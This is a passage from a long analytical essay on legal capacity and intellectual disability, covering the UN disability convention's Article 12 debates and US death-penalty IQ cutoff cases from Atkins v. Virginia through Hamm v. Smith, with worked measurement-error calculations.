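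The negotiators eventually agreed on a text that neither allowed nor banned substitute decisions. Amita Dhanda, who took part, compared the crucial paragraph to a periscope through which each person could see what they wanted. The dispute nearly reopened at the last session over a footnote stating that in Arabic, Chinese and Russian "legal capacity" meant only the capacity to hold rights. Delegates removed the footnote after heated argument.

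Lawyers still disagree about what this history proves. Wayne Martin and his colleagues at the University of Essex found no state that had explicitly called for abolishing substitute decision-making. Series and Nilsson point out that Mexico and Lebanon had argued against it. But Canada, Australia, Norway and five other states declared when they ratified the Convention that they understood Article 12 to permit guardianship or something like it. They are unlikely to have signed a text that plainly forbade it.

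### General Comment No. 1

In 2014 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities adopted General Comment No. 1 to correct what it called a general misunderstanding of Article 12. The Committee endorsed "universal legal capacity", meaning that all people have legal capacity regardless of disability or decision-making skills. States may still restrict it for reasons such as bankruptcy or a criminal conviction, but only if the same rules apply to everyone.

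The Committee objects that assessors using the functional approach discriminate and cannot see into another mind. Both objections are partly about measurement, like the objection that Carrie Buck was not really feeble-minded, so they would weaken if assessments improved. The psychiatrists in the study by Wong and colleagues nearly always agreed about who had capacity, so the Committee's doubt about accuracy is probably too broad when applied to simple decisions.

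But the Committee also holds that even an actual deficit in mental capacity cannot justify denying legal capacity. Better tests would not answer this objection, because it is to the inference from mental deficit to loss of legal capacity. The Committee's position would have protected Emma Buck from losing her rights over a score, even if the score was correct. It also goes further than the threshold view that López Torres relied on, because it removes the threshold.

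States must abolish substitute decision-making, including guardianship; offering support alongside it is not enough. They must make support available at little or no cost, and a person may refuse it. Access to support should not depend on a capacity assessment. Supporters must follow the person's will and preferences, including a wish to take risks, and may not decide according to their "best interests".

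The Committee defined substitute decision-making by three features joined with "and": the person loses legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker against her will, and the decision-maker follows her objective best interests. Series and Nilsson say the Committee should have written "or", which matters because relatives and doctors in England often make best-interests decisions without any appointment. The UN replaced the paragraph in a one-page correction, *General comment no. 1 (2014), Article 12, Equal recognition before the law* (2018).

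### An urgent operation on an unconscious patient

Suppose the woman who refused gallbladder surgery arrives at hospital a year later, unconscious with a severe infection. Her surgeon thinks she will probably die unless he removes the gallbladder tonight. She cannot express a preference or make a decision, even with support.

The surgeon must first make significant efforts to find out what she wants. He can look for a written directive, call people who know her and, if it is safe to wait, see whether she wakes. If these efforts fail, the Committee requires a "best interpretation of will and preferences". Whoever decides must work out what she would most likely choose, based on everything known about her.

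Her earlier refusal is evidence, but she was weighing her fear of the anaesthetic against pain, not death. If her sister reports that she was looking forward to a holiday and had always accepted treatment for serious illness, the best interpretation is that she would want the operation. If she had told several people, calmly and over many years, that she would rather die than have an anaesthetic, the surgeon should not remove her gallbladder.

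Under English law, someone deciding in her best interests must also consider her past wishes, and would probably reach the same result in the first version. In the second, he could treat her wishes as one factor and give more weight to saving her life, which the Committee's standard does not allow.

For a man who has had a profound intellectual disability since birth and has never used language, there is much less to interpret. His family may know that he likes music and hates strangers touching him, but nobody can infer from that what he would want done about abdominal surgery. They will probably assume that he wants to live and be free of pain, as most people do. A best-interests decision-maker would assume the same, so the two standards lead to much the same result here.

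According to Series and Nilsson, critics such as Freeman and colleagues argue that coma shows why the ban on substitute decisions needs exceptions. Supporters of universal legal capacity call a choice like the surgeon's a "facilitated decision" and count it as support. The philosophers Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers compare the helper to a prosthesis through which the patient herself decides. This comparison is not very convincing, because if the woman wakes up and learns that others misjudged her wishes, she will hardly regard the operation as her own decision. Many supporters of Article 12 therefore prefer to admit that the helper decides, which also makes it easier to hold the helper to legal duties.

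The General Comment is unclear on this point. The Committee forbids substitutes from consenting to treatment and recommends that nobody make decisions about a person's body without that person's free and informed consent. Read literally, this would leave the unconscious woman to die. The Committee presumably meant a best interpretation of her will and preferences to be enough, but it did not explain how that fits with the consent requirement.

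### A clear refusal without understanding

A conscious patient is a harder case for the Committee than the coma patients critics usually raise. Suppose a man with a severe intellectual disability has appendicitis. He pushes the doctors away whenever they approach, and neither his family nor pictures can make him understand that he may die. His preference is clear, and the best-interpretation standard applies only when nobody can determine the person's will. If his refusal has the same legal force as anyone else's, the doctors must respect it.

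Some psychiatrists and lawyers think this would abandon him. They see guardianship and mental health law as protecting disabled people's rights, including the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has taken the view that states may have a duty to give life-saving treatment to a person who lacks mental capacity, even against his will. A European government that followed the Committee's reading of the UN disability convention could therefore breach the European Convention on Human Rights.

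Supporters of universal legal capacity answer partly by pointing to what substitute decision-makers have done with their power, including forced treatment, sterilisation and lifelong confinement in institutions. Tina Minkowitz, a lawyer who represented psychiatric survivors in the negotiations, has said she would rather die than undergo forced psychiatry again. But Series and Nilsson note that disabled people disagree among themselves about this. The activist Anne Plumb objects to the kind of intervention psychiatric patients receive, not to intervention itself. People with dementia, perhaps the largest group affected in industrialised countries, seem to have had little part in the negotiations.

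Another answer is that the man's will may differ from his preference. The psychiatrist George Szmukler defines a person's will by their deep and fairly stable values, so a patient with severe anorexia might prefer not to eat even though their will is to live. Germany's Constitutional Court made a similar distinction in 2016 between a "natural" and a "free" will. On this view, the doctors could operate because the man values his life. But they would have to ask what he understands and how his refusal fits his values before concluding that it does not express his will, and those questions bring back much of the functional test. To avoid that, the legal scholars Eilionóir Flynn and Anna Arstein-Kerslake suggest presuming that people intend what they do. This would protect patients from clever reinterpretations of their choices, but it would also let this man die.

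Flynn and Arstein-Kerslake have also proposed letting the state intervene against anyone, disabled or not, who faces imminent and serious harm. Under their proposal, a police officer could pull someone back from a high roof, but a doctor could not force-feed or forcibly medicate a patient. Minkowitz objects that they give no principle for protecting some kinds of bodily autonomy and not others, and it isn't obvious whether the proposal would allow a forced appendix operation.

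Liz Brosnan and Flynn would respect any clear refusal by a patient who has proper information and is free from coercion. But they also treat understanding as essential to consent, and Series and Nilsson infer that a refusal based on a misunderstanding might then be invalid or unclear. If so, a small functional test of understanding remains. Without one, it is hard to see how anyone could justify operating on the man with appendicitis but not on a woman who understands and refuses.

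### A functional test for everyone

Several lawyers and psychiatrists propose, as a compromise, keeping the functional test but dropping the requirement of an impairment, which English law still imposes. Anyone who failed the test would lack capacity for the decision in question, whatever the cause. Szmukler and two colleagues give the example of a patient who becomes delirious after a bad reaction to heart medicine. Martin's example is someone who has drunk too much on a Saturday night.

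| | English Act | Same test without the impairment requirement | General Comment No. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with an IQ of 65 understands the operation and refuses | Her refusal stands | Her refusal stands | Her refusal stands |
| Man with a severe intellectual disability refuses but cannot understand | Others decide | Others decide | His refusal appears to stand |
| Healthy man cannot follow his mortgage agreement, even with help | He may sign | He lacks capacity to sign | He may sign |
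| Unconscious patient needs surgery | Others decide in her best interests | Others decide | Others follow the best interpretation of her will |

The healthy man with the mortgage illustrates the drawback of equal treatment. Under a disability-neutral test, either the law interferes with people it has so far left alone, or judges must set the standard low enough that ordinary borrowers pass. In 1993 the Law Commission defended the impairment requirement by arguing that the functional test was hard to define and not enough on its own.

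If everyone had to take the same mental test, disabled people would still fail it more often. Lawyers call it indirect discrimination when an equal rule disadvantages one group more than others without an acceptable justification. Series and Nilsson give the example of the Czech Republic, which used IQ tests to decide which children went to special schools and sent a disproportionate number of Roma children there. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights accepted statistics on this disparity as evidence of indirect discrimination.

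Drunkenness and fever are poor answers to this objection because they pass within hours or days, and nobody places a drunk man under guardianship or sends him to an institution for life. Assessors would also still test mostly disabled people, because carers and doctors can see their choices, while a bad decision by someone who lives without help usually goes unnoticed.

Defenders of the neutral test therefore have to argue that its unequal effect is justified. They have a fair case if the assessor tests only the abilities the decision requires, because understanding an operation bears more directly on refusing it than an IQ rank does on a child's whole education. Their case is weaker for long-term measures that cover many decisions. The Committee would reject the argument in both cases, since it accepts no deficit in decision-making as a justification.

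### Reforms in Peru, Colombia and Ireland

When Series and Nilsson wrote, no state had entirely abolished substitute decision-making. Peru came closer in 2018, when Legislative Decree 1384 ended guardianship based on disability and allowed disabled adults to choose supporters before a notary or judge. If a person cannot express her will even after real efforts to communicate with her, a judge can appoint a supporter, who should follow the best interpretation of her will. Colombia's Law 1996 of 2019 presumed that all disabled adults have legal capacity, banned new guardianship orders and required judges to review existing ones.

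The number of new guardianship orders is a poor measure of success, because a ban reduces it even if no one's life changes. Better measures are whether banks and hospitals accept a disabled person's signature and whether supporters follow her wishes. UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Commemorates the Twentieth Anniversary* (2026) reports that Awa Dabo, the UN Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights, described the reforms in Peru, Colombia, Costa Rica and Spain as first steps and implementation as the central challenge.

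Evidence on support is encouraging but thin. A pilot in South Australia found it a workable alternative to guardianship in many cases. A systematic review by Davidson and others found some evidence that support schemes improved people's decision-making skills, confidence and sense of control. In an earlier review, Nina Kohn and Jeremy Blumenthal warned that it was too early to rule out undue influence by supporters. Series and Nilsson reply that there is just as little evidence about how guardianship works, and that support should not have to meet a higher standard.

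Ireland chose something closer to the compromise. Its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 has a functional test with no impairment requirement and provides for several levels of support. It is also meant to abolish wardship, under which a court took over an adult's affairs. The Act took effect in April 2023. The National Advocacy Service's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the service's advocates had supported 49 wards through the discharge process by the end of 2025. This figure covers only one service's caseload and doesn't show how people fared after discharge.

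The Irish Act still allows a judge to appoint someone to decide for a person who lacks capacity. In August 2026 the government told the UN that it would keep its reservation to the Convention and allow substitute decisions where "necessary", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026).

### The Committee's findings in 2025 and 2026

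The Committee has maintained its position. According to the International Disability Alliance, in 2025 it told Finland to eliminate all forms of substitute decision-making, noting that many disabled people there remained under guardianship despite reforms. It criticised Canada for a British Columbia mental health law that deems patients to have consented to treatment. It also urged the European Union to halt plans for member states to join a treaty under which countries recognise each other's guardianship orders.

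Disability Insider's *UN disability rights committee publishes findings on 5 nations* summarises the Committee's August 2026 findings. The Committee called on Chile to repeal the provisions that let courts declare disabled people legally incapable. It found that capacity restrictions still affected thousands of people in Lithuania, where a supported decision-making pilot covered only some regions. It also objected to a draft civil code in Slovakia that kept the "best interest" principle.

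On 27 August 2026 the Committee also adopted General Comment No. 11, on political participation, warning that legal capacity laws may restrict disabled people's ability to set up and lead their own organisations (quoted in Schőnviszky, 2026, *UN CRPD Committee Adopts General Comment No. 11*). The Committee had already held that a person's decision-making ability cannot justify excluding them from voting, standing for election or serving on a jury.

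General comments are authoritative but do not bind national courts. The Committee's decisions on individual complaints can have more force. According to a UN meeting record, Spain's Supreme Court confirmed in November 2023 that these decisions bind Spain. But only about two-thirds of states have accepted the complaints procedure, and UN Geneva reports that many have entered reservations on legal capacity.

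If a person's choices always count in law, he is responsible for his crimes as well as his contracts. Many disabled defendants would not welcome this consequence of universal legal capacity. The UN human rights office concluded in 2009 that Article 12 requires states to abolish criminal defences based on mental or intellectual disability. In 2025 the Committee criticised Viet Nam's penal code for treating disability as a reason to reduce criminal responsibility, which the Committee thought denied disabled defendants due process. Supporters of universal legal capacity would rely on defences open to everyone, such as mistake or duress. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum fears that more people with mental disabilities would go to prison. John Dawson, another critic, adds that a court must judge the inner workings of a defendant's mind to decide whether he intended a crime, which the Committee says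 assessors of capacity cannot reliably do.

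## Atkins v. Virginia and Hall v. Florida: the score of 70 in death penalty law

American courts hold people with intellectual disabilities responsible for their crimes, but since Atkins v. Virginia in 2002 no state may execute them. A prisoner who relies on this rule makes an Atkins claim and has to prove that he has an intellectual disability. He contests his death sentence, which in Virginia became life imprisonment if he succeeded, but does not argue that he was unfit for trial or should go free. Because the diagnosis requires low intellectual functioning, a point or two on an IQ test can determine whether the state may execute him.

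### Liability to execution and the power to decide

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), U.S. Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens recalled Georgia's 1986 execution of Jerome Bowden. After public protests, the state's pardons board postponed the execution so that a psychologist could test Bowden, whose IQ turned out to be 65. The board let the execution go ahead the next day because it concluded that Bowden understood the nature of his crime and his punishment.

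The woman who refused gallbladder surgery also has an IQ of 65, and the functional approach protects her right to refuse if she understands the operation. The board applied a similar test to Bowden, and his understanding led to his execution.

A capacity assessor only has to decide whether a patient reaches a threshold. A court sentencing a murderer has already found him responsible and has to decide how much he is to blame. American law reserves execution for the worst murderers, so judges have to compare one offender with another, which they have no reason to do with patients.

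Michelle M.'s independence helped her keep her legal rights, but in a death penalty case a prosecutor would use a similar record against a prisoner who claimed to be disabled. The burden of proof is on whoever says that a patient lacks capacity, so a patient with a doubtful score remains free to decide. But a state can require a prisoner to prove his own disability, and a doubtful score can then lead to his execution.

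### Atkins's trial and the rule in Penry

In August 1996 Daryl Atkins and William Jones abducted Eric Nesbitt, an airman, in Virginia. They made him withdraw $200 from a cash machine and drove him to a deserted place, where one of them shot him eight times. Each man blamed the other. The jury believed Jones, who had escaped the death penalty by agreeing to testify against Atkins.

Evan Nelson, a psychologist called by the defence, gave Atkins the third edition of the WAIS and obtained an IQ of 59. He also interviewed Atkins's family and jail staff, read Atkins's school records, and diagnosed a mild intellectual disability. Nelson had evaluated more than 40 defendants in death penalty cases, and Atkins was only the second to meet the criteria.

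At a second sentencing hearing, the prosecution called another psychologist, Stanton Samenow, who thought Atkins was of "average intelligence, at least". Samenow had interviewed Atkins twice but had not given him an intelligence test. He said Atkins had done terribly at school because he chose not to pay attention. If Nelson's score was roughly right, Samenow's estimate was about 40 points too high. The jury still sentenced Atkins to death, as an earlier jury had.

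Virginia's highest court upheld Atkins's death sentence and refused to commute it "merely because of his IQ score". In a dispute about guardianship or surgery, the same refusal to rely on a score would have protected a person with a low one. Two dissenting judges opposed the execution by citing Atkins's mental age, which they put between 9 and 12. Virginia had earlier used mental age against Carrie Buck.

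The Virginia majority relied on Penry v. Lynaugh (1989), in which the U.S. Supreme Court had declined to ban the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. At that time, Georgia and Maryland were the only death penalty states that exempted them. The justices thought this too few to show a national consensus, even counting the 14 states that had no death penalty. Under Penry, a jury had to be able to treat the disability as a reason for a lighter sentence, but it could still choose death. The case also showed that evidence of a disability could hurt the defendant, because jurors might take it as a sign of future dangerousness.

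### Why the Court banned these executions

The Eighth Amendment forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". Judges interpret the phrase by present standards of decency, which they infer mainly from state legislation. By 2002 another 16 states had exempted people with intellectual disabilities, bringing the total to 18 of the 38 states with the death penalty. Justice Stevens put more weight on the direction of change than on the number of states. No state had reversed its exemption, although laws that protect violent criminals are rarely popular. The Court ruled for Atkins, six to three.

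The majority also thought the legislators were right. Stevens argued that people with intellectual disabilities are less blameworthy because they are by definition less able to understand information, learn from mistakes, reason, control their impulses and read other people's reactions. The Court had already held that the average murderer is not culpable enough to deserve death, so an offender who is less culpable than average cannot deserve it either. The threat of execution is also less likely to deter someone who acts on impulse, and exempting him does not weaken the threat to anyone else.

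Stevens also worried about mistakes at trial. A man with an intellectual disability may confess to a crime he did not commit, give his lawyer little help and make a poor witness. Jurors may misread his manner as a lack of remorse. This argument would support some special protection even if the defendant were as much to blame as anyone else.

In Atkins, Justice Stevens quoted two professional bodies' definitions of intellectual disability in footnotes rather than writing one for the Court. He noted that the mild form typically covers IQs from 50–55 to "approximately 70", and in another footnote he gave 70 to 75 as the usual cutoff. He left the states to develop "appropriate ways to enforce" the ban. State legislators and judges therefore started with an approximate number, which some of them turned into an exact cutoff.

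### Scalia's objections

Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented with two colleagues, argued that 47 percent of the death penalty states did not make a consensus. By his count, only seven of the 18 banned these executions in all cases, because most of the other laws did not cover people convicted of earlier crimes. He added that every death penalty state had allowed the practice 14 years before, so almost any change had to be in the direction Stevens found significant. This is a good criticism, because it means the trend was weak evidence of a consensus.

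Scalia objected to the argument about blame, saying that culpability depends on the crime as well as on the criminal's mind. He asked how anyone could know that a mildly disabled man who tortures his victim to death is less culpable than the average murderer in a robbery gone wrong. He wanted juries to weigh both the crime and the criminal's mind in each case.

The objection applies to any status rule, and some cases strengthen it. Suppose a man reasons no better than Atkins after a brain injury at thirty. He has no Atkins claim, because his disability did not begin in childhood, but it is hard to see why he would be more to blame for the same crime.

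Scalia's alternative works only if juries and judges give a disability fair weight, and Florida's treatment of Freddie Lee Hall suggests they may not. Before Atkins, the judge who resentenced Hall found substantial evidence that he had been intellectually disabled all his life, but still sentenced him to death and said that his disabilities could not "justify, excuse or extenuate" his guilt.

A mistaken status rule also does less damage in death penalty law than in capacity law. A murderer wrongly exempted from execution can still be imprisoned for life, while a patient wrongly classed as incapable loses a decision she was entitled to make.

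Scalia also predicted that prisoners would fake the symptoms of intellectual disability. A defendant who pretends to be insane may end up in a mental institution, but in his view one who fakes an intellectual disability "risks nothing at all".

### What happened to Daryl Atkins

The justices did not decide whether Atkins had an intellectual disability. Virginia's legislature passed an emergency law that adopted the usual three-part definition, which required the disability to begin before age 18. Another jury then had to decide whether Atkins met it.

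By that time his scores had risen, which weakened his case against execution. The New York Times reported in February 2005 that a defence expert had obtained an IQ of 74 the year before and the prosecution's expert 76 (quoted by the blogger isteve in *Inmate's Rising I.Q. Score Could Mean His Death*, 2005). Nelson thought the scores had risen because constant contact with lawyers had given Atkins more intellectual stimulation than he had received in his late teens (Death Penalty Information Center, *Virginia Insists on Execution Even in Close Case of Mental Retardation*, 2005).

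Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 15-point rise from 59 to 74. If the standard error of measurement (SEM) is 3 points, two scores from the same person will typically differ by about 4 points (3 × √2). The test's norms had also aged six more years, which would add about 2 points at the traditional rate. Either the first score was too low or Atkins had become better at the test. Either way, a score from 2004 is poor evidence of how well he could reason on the night of the murder, which is what matters for blame.

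The score of 76 probably came from Samenow's test, so practice may also have inflated it. *Daryl Renard Atkins v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (Kinser, 2006) describes how Samenow arrived at the prison in 2004 to give Atkins the WAIS. Atkins told him that a defence psychologist had given him the same test two days earlier. Samenow had brought no other intelligence test, so he gave it anyway. He later admitted that psychologists do not generally do this, because practice improves the second result.

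In August 2005 the jury found that Atkins did not have an intellectual disability, and the state set an execution date in December. The Virginia Supreme Court overturned the finding in June 2006. The law required an expert skilled in measuring adaptive behaviour, but Samenow, the state's expert, had never given a standardised test of it. He said that Atkins was the first person he had assessed for this disability. The trial judge had also erred by telling prospective jurors that another jury had sentenced Atkins to death.

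The case then ended for an unrelated reason. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Daryl Atkins Case*, a judge learned in 2008 that prosecutors had coached Jones while he was giving his statement and had withheld the evidence from Atkins's lawyers. The judge changed the sentence to life without parole, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the change by five votes to two, as HeraldNet's *Life for man who led to ban on executing retarded* (2009) reports. Barger's *Avoiding Atkins v. Virginia* notes that people had expected Atkins's mental status to decide the case, but prosecutorial misconduct saved his life. No court ever finally settled whether he had an intellectual disability.

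### Hall v. Florida

In 1978, Freddie Lee Hall and an accomplice kidnapped and murdered Karol Hurst, who was 21 and pregnant. Hall's teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled, and his siblings remembered that he walked and talked late. His mother beat him for being slow. After the Atkins ruling, he asked a Florida court to set aside his death sentence and waited more than five years for a hearing.

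Florida's statute required an IQ score two or more standard deviations below the mean, and it did not bar judges from allowing for measurement error. But the state's highest court treated 70 as a fixed limit, so a prisoner without a score of 70 or below could not use other evidence to prove his disability. Hall had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years, with scores from 60 to 80. The Florida court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons. The remaining seven ranged from 71 to 80, so his claim failed regardless of what his teachers and family had observed.

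The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2014 by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy faulted Florida's rule for treating a score as final, although a clinician would also consider how the person had coped with daily life, and for treating it as exact, although every score has a margin of error.

A more accurate test would reduce Kennedy's concern about the margin of error, but it would not answer his objection to treating the score as final. He wrote that intellectual disability "is a condition, not a number", and a man who really has an IQ of 72 may manage his life as badly as people with much lower scores. Critics of Buck v. Bell can likewise object to the measurement or to what the judges inferred from it.

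Under *Hall v. Florida*, a prisoner whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be allowed to present other evidence of intellectual disability, including evidence of adaptive deficits, though his claim may still fail. The Court did not decide whether Hall was intellectually disabled. It also did not rule on fixed cutoffs of 75 or higher, because Hall had not challenged them.

The majority and the dissent also disagreed about how other states treated scores near 70. Kennedy counted at most nine states with a strict limit of 70 and concluded that in 41 states a score of 71 would not automatically make a prisoner eligible for execution. Justice Samuel Alito replied that 19 of those 41 had abolished the death penalty or long suspended it. By Alito's count, 12 of the other 31 states took the standard error of measurement into account, 10 did not require it and 9 had not decided.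 A state that executes nobody has no need to decide how to read a prisoner's score, so Alito's count is the better guide to opinion on this point. The statistical argument for the ruling is therefore stronger than the argument from national consensus.

### Why 71 and 70 cannot be told apart

Hall's most recent test had an SEM of 2.16. Suppose a man takes that test once, and chance is the only source of error. The probability that his true score is 70 or below depends on how many SEMs separate his result from 70. For a score of 71:

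(71 − 70) ÷ 2.16 = 0.46

About 32 percent of a bell-shaped curve lies more than 0.46 standard deviations below its centre, so there is roughly a one in three chance that his true score is 70 or less. The same calculation for other scores gives:

| Score on the test | 95 percent confidence interval | Chance that the true score is 70 or below |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 66 to 74 | 50 percent |
| 71 | 67 to 75 | 32 percent |
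| 72 | 68 to 76 | 18 percent |
| 74 | 70 to 78 | 3 percent |
| 76 | 72 to 80 | less than 1 percent |

Kennedy gave a slightly wider range for a score of 71, from 66 to 76, because he used a margin of five points.

If one prisoner scores 70 and another scores 71, the typical error in the difference between their scores is 2.16 × √2, or about 3 points, three times the difference itself. In about 37 of every 100 such pairs, the man who scored 70 would have the higher true score. Florida would still have considered other evidence only for the man who scored 70.

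### Alito's objections

Alito accepted that a single score is uncertain, but he thought Florida had a better way to deal with this, which was to let a prisoner take several tests and submit all the results. Random errors tend to cancel out over many tests, so a prisoner who scores above 70 every time is much less likely to have a true score below 70 than one who scores above 70 on a single test. Kennedy answered only that combining scores is complicated, and that a flawed test can give the same wrong result repeatedly. Alito replied that by this reasoning even scores of 90 or 100 would prove nothing.

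Alito had the stronger argument on this point, at least against counting one score of 71 as though the others did not exist. His argument is less convincing for Hall himself, because the Florida court had left out the two lowest scores. The Court faced the problem again in 2026 in Hamm v. Smith, where a prisoner had five scores above 70 and there was no agreed way to combine them.

Alito also relied on the burden of proof. Hall conceded that a state may require a prisoner to show that he is more likely than not to be disabled, and a score of 72 on a test with an SEM of 2 leaves only a 17 percent chance that the true score is 70 or below. But a burden of proof governs how a judge decides once the evidence is in, and Florida stopped the prisoner before he could present most of it. A 17 percent chance can justify gathering more evidence, as when a doctor orders a biopsy after a scan shows that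 chance of cancer.

Alito replied that intellectual functioning and adaptive functioning are separate parts of the diagnosis, so evidence that a man cannot cope with daily life does not show that his IQ is low. Chaim, in the 2009 New York guardianship case, is an example. But when a score is borderline, the way a man learned at school and handled money helps show how well he reasons. A judge can consider that evidence and still find that his difficulties have another cause.

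Alito was also right, on a smaller matter, that states could not tell whether the Constitution required them to use 75, a margin of one SEM, or a margin of two. Kennedy took 75 as the top of the uncertain range because professional bodies used a margin of about five points. But on Hall's latest test, two SEMs are only 4.3 points, so a score of 75 falls just outside the 95 percent interval around 70.

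In his Hall dissent, Justice Alito also distrusted the professional bodies' definitions. AAIDD, then under another name, raised its IQ guideline from 70 to a range of 70 to 75 in 1992 and returned to approximately 70 in 2002. It is strange for a man's constitutional protection to depend on which edition of a manual is current. Clinicians also write these definitions mainly to decide who needs services, and a person can need a lot of help without being less to blame for a murder.

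### Moore v. Texas

Three years after Hall, in *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a case in which judges had acknowledged the margin of error in an IQ score and then given reasons to disregard it. Bobby James Moore shot a shop clerk during a robbery in 1980, when he was 20. At 13, he did not understand the days of the week or that subtraction is the reverse of addition. He failed every subject in the ninth grade, left school and lived on the streets, where he kept eating from rubbish bins after getting food poisoning twice.

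A trial-level judge accepted six of Moore's IQ scores, which averaged 70.66, and found that he had an intellectual disability. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals accepted only two, 78 and 74. With a margin of error of five points, the score of 74 gave a range of 69 to 79. The court dismissed the lower end of that range on the grounds that Moore had probably been depressed and had not tried hard, and concluded that his IQ was above 70.

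Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, held that other reasons to doubt a result could not shrink the test's own margin of error. Because Moore's range extended below 70, the Texas court had to consider how he functioned in daily life. Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that the outcome depended on a one-point difference, since the range began at 69 rather than 70. Ginsburg answered that the score did not settle the case either way and only required the court to continue its inquiry.

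The Texas judges had in fact looked at Moore's daily life, but with the help of seven questions that their court had made up in 2004 in a case called Briseno. Among other things, a judge was to ask:

- whether family, friends and teachers had thought the person was disabled when he was growing up
- whether he could make plans and carry them out
- whether he led other people or followed them
- whether he could lie effectively in his own interest
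- whether the crime had required forethought and complex planning.

The Texas court cited no medical or legal authority for these questions. It wanted to identify the people Texans would agree to exempt, and it suspected that Texans might not exempt people with mild disabilities. But the Atkins ban covers everyone with an intellectual disability, including those whose disability is mild. Ginsburg rejected the questions because they rested on lay stereotypes. A judge who relied on them could easily have concluded that Michelle M. had no disability.

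The Texas judges had also counted it against Moore that he mowed lawns, played pool for money and survived on the streets. Clinicians look for significant deficits and do not offset them with unrelated strengths. Texas used current medical standards to diagnose schoolchildren and young offenders, but used the Briseno questions only for people facing execution. All the justices, including Roberts and the two other dissenters, agreed that the questions were unacceptable.

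When the case went back to Texas, the Court of Criminal Appeals again found that Moore was not intellectually disabled. In 2019 the Supreme Court reversed that decision too. It held that Moore had shown that he was, and criticised the Texas judges for repeating much of the reasoning that the 2017 ruling had rejected.

### Would a fixed line be fairer?

Moore's case supports arguments both for and against a fixed cutoff. Once judges may look beyond the score, some will apply their own ideas of what a disabled person is like. Alito warned that assessments of adaptive behaviour are largely subjective, so two similar prisoners may get different results from different judges. A fixed cutoff avoids this because everyone with a score of 71 gets the same result.

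A fixed cutoff treats equal scores equally, but it can treat people of the same ability differently, because a man who scored 71 might have scored 69 on another morning. Florida's cutoff was also conclusive only against the prisoner, since a score of 71 ended his claim but a score of 69 only let him try to prove the rest of the diagnosis. The Marshall Project's *The Life-or-Death Test* (2015) reports that in one week of January 2015 Georgia executed Warren Hill, whose lawyers said he had an IQ of 70, and Texas was about to execute Robert Ladd, whose lawyer cited a score of 67. Anyone who favours a fixed cutoff for the sake of equality should want it to protect everyone below it, but states have not generally gone that far. According to Alito, Arkansas and Nebraska presume a disability below a certain score, 65 or 70, but the prosecution may rebut the presumption.

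Scores can also be manipulated. Dorf on Law's *Adjusting IQ Scores For Eligibility for Execution* (2015) criticises the practice, accepted by some courts, of raising minority defendants' scores to make them eligible for execution. A strict rule against adjusting scores would prevent this, but where a score above 70 ends the claim, an increase of a few points is enough to expose a man to execution, and he cannot answer it with evidence about his life.

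Predictability is a better argument for a fixed cutoff, because these cases take years and cause uncertainty for victims' families as well as prisoners. A cutoff would shorten them if the parties agreed on the prisoner's score, but they dispute which scores to admit. Hall's lowest score was 71, or 60 if the two scores the court excluded are counted. Moore's scores averaged about 71 on the tests one judge selected and 76 on those the appeal court selected. A fixed cutoff at 70 encourages these disputes, since one admitted score may decide the case.

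Alito cited experts who hold that people can score below their ability on an IQ test but not above it. If so, a score above 70 is hard to fake and deserves more trust than a low one. This is true of deliberate faking, so a sharp drop in a prisoner's score after his arrest is good reason for suspicion. But practice, lucky guesses and old norms can push a score above a person's real level. Samenow's test is a likely example, because the same test had been given two days earlier.

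The best protection against faking is evidence from before the crime, because a man on death row can give a psychologist wrong answers but can't change his school records. The examiner who tested Moore in 2013 rejected his score of 59 because Moore had apparently not tried his best, but this didn't affect the evidence from his childhood. A rule that excludes school records and relies on tests taken in prison leaves out the evidence that is hardest to fake.

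Despite these advantages, a cutoff of 70 lets a state execute some people because of measurement error. Of 100 prisoners who each score 71 on a single test like Hall's, about 32 have a true score of 70 or below. Some of those 32 will not meet the rest of the definition of intellectual disability, but a court cannot find out which ones do if it refuses to hear more evidence. Moving the cutoff to 76 would reduce the number to fewer than one in 100. It would also require more hearings, but that seems a small burden when the penalty is death.

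A fixed cutoff is easier to justify for age than for IQ. Defenders of an IQ cutoff can point to Roper v. Simmons (2005), in which the Supreme Court banned execution for crimes committed before the age of 18. Someone who committed murder a week after turning 18 can't avoid execution under this rule by showing that he was as immature as a 17-year-old. Both cutoffs are arbitrary, since a birthday or one IQ point doesn't change how blameworthy a person is. But age can be known exactly and is the whole legal test in Roper, while an IQ score is an uncertain measure of only one of the three parts of a diagnosis of intellectual disability.

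## Hamm v. Smith: five scores above 70 and no agreed way to combine them

Most prisoners who bring Atkins claims have taken more than one IQ test, so judges need to know what several scores mean together. The Supreme Court left this question open in *Hall v. Florida* and again in *Hamm v. Smith*, 608 U.S. 278 (2026). Joseph Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, had five scores, all between 72 and 78. The justices dismissed the state's appeal without deciding how to combine the scores, which left in place a ruling that Alabama may not execute him.

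### Smith's history and his scores

In November 1997, two days after leaving prison, Smith and an accomplice robbed Durk Van Dam in an isolated part of Mobile County and beat him to death. A jury convicted Smith of murder and recommended a death sentence, which the judge imposed.

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, describes Smith's childhood in *Smith v. Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections* (2023). His father and stepfather both beat him. Teachers called him a slow learner from the first grade, and in the third grade, at age eight, he still needed help with first-grade work. In the seventh grade his school put him in a programme for children with mild intellectual disability. He failed that year and the next, then dropped out.

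| When Smith took the test | Who gave it | Score | Range given in evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third grade | His school | 75 | None |
| Sixth grade | His school | 74 | None |
| 1998, before sentencing | James Chudy, for the defence | 72 | 69 to 75 |
| Before the 2017 hearing | John Fabian, for the defence | 78 | 72 to 83 |
| 2017 | Glen King, for the state | 74 | 70 to 79 |

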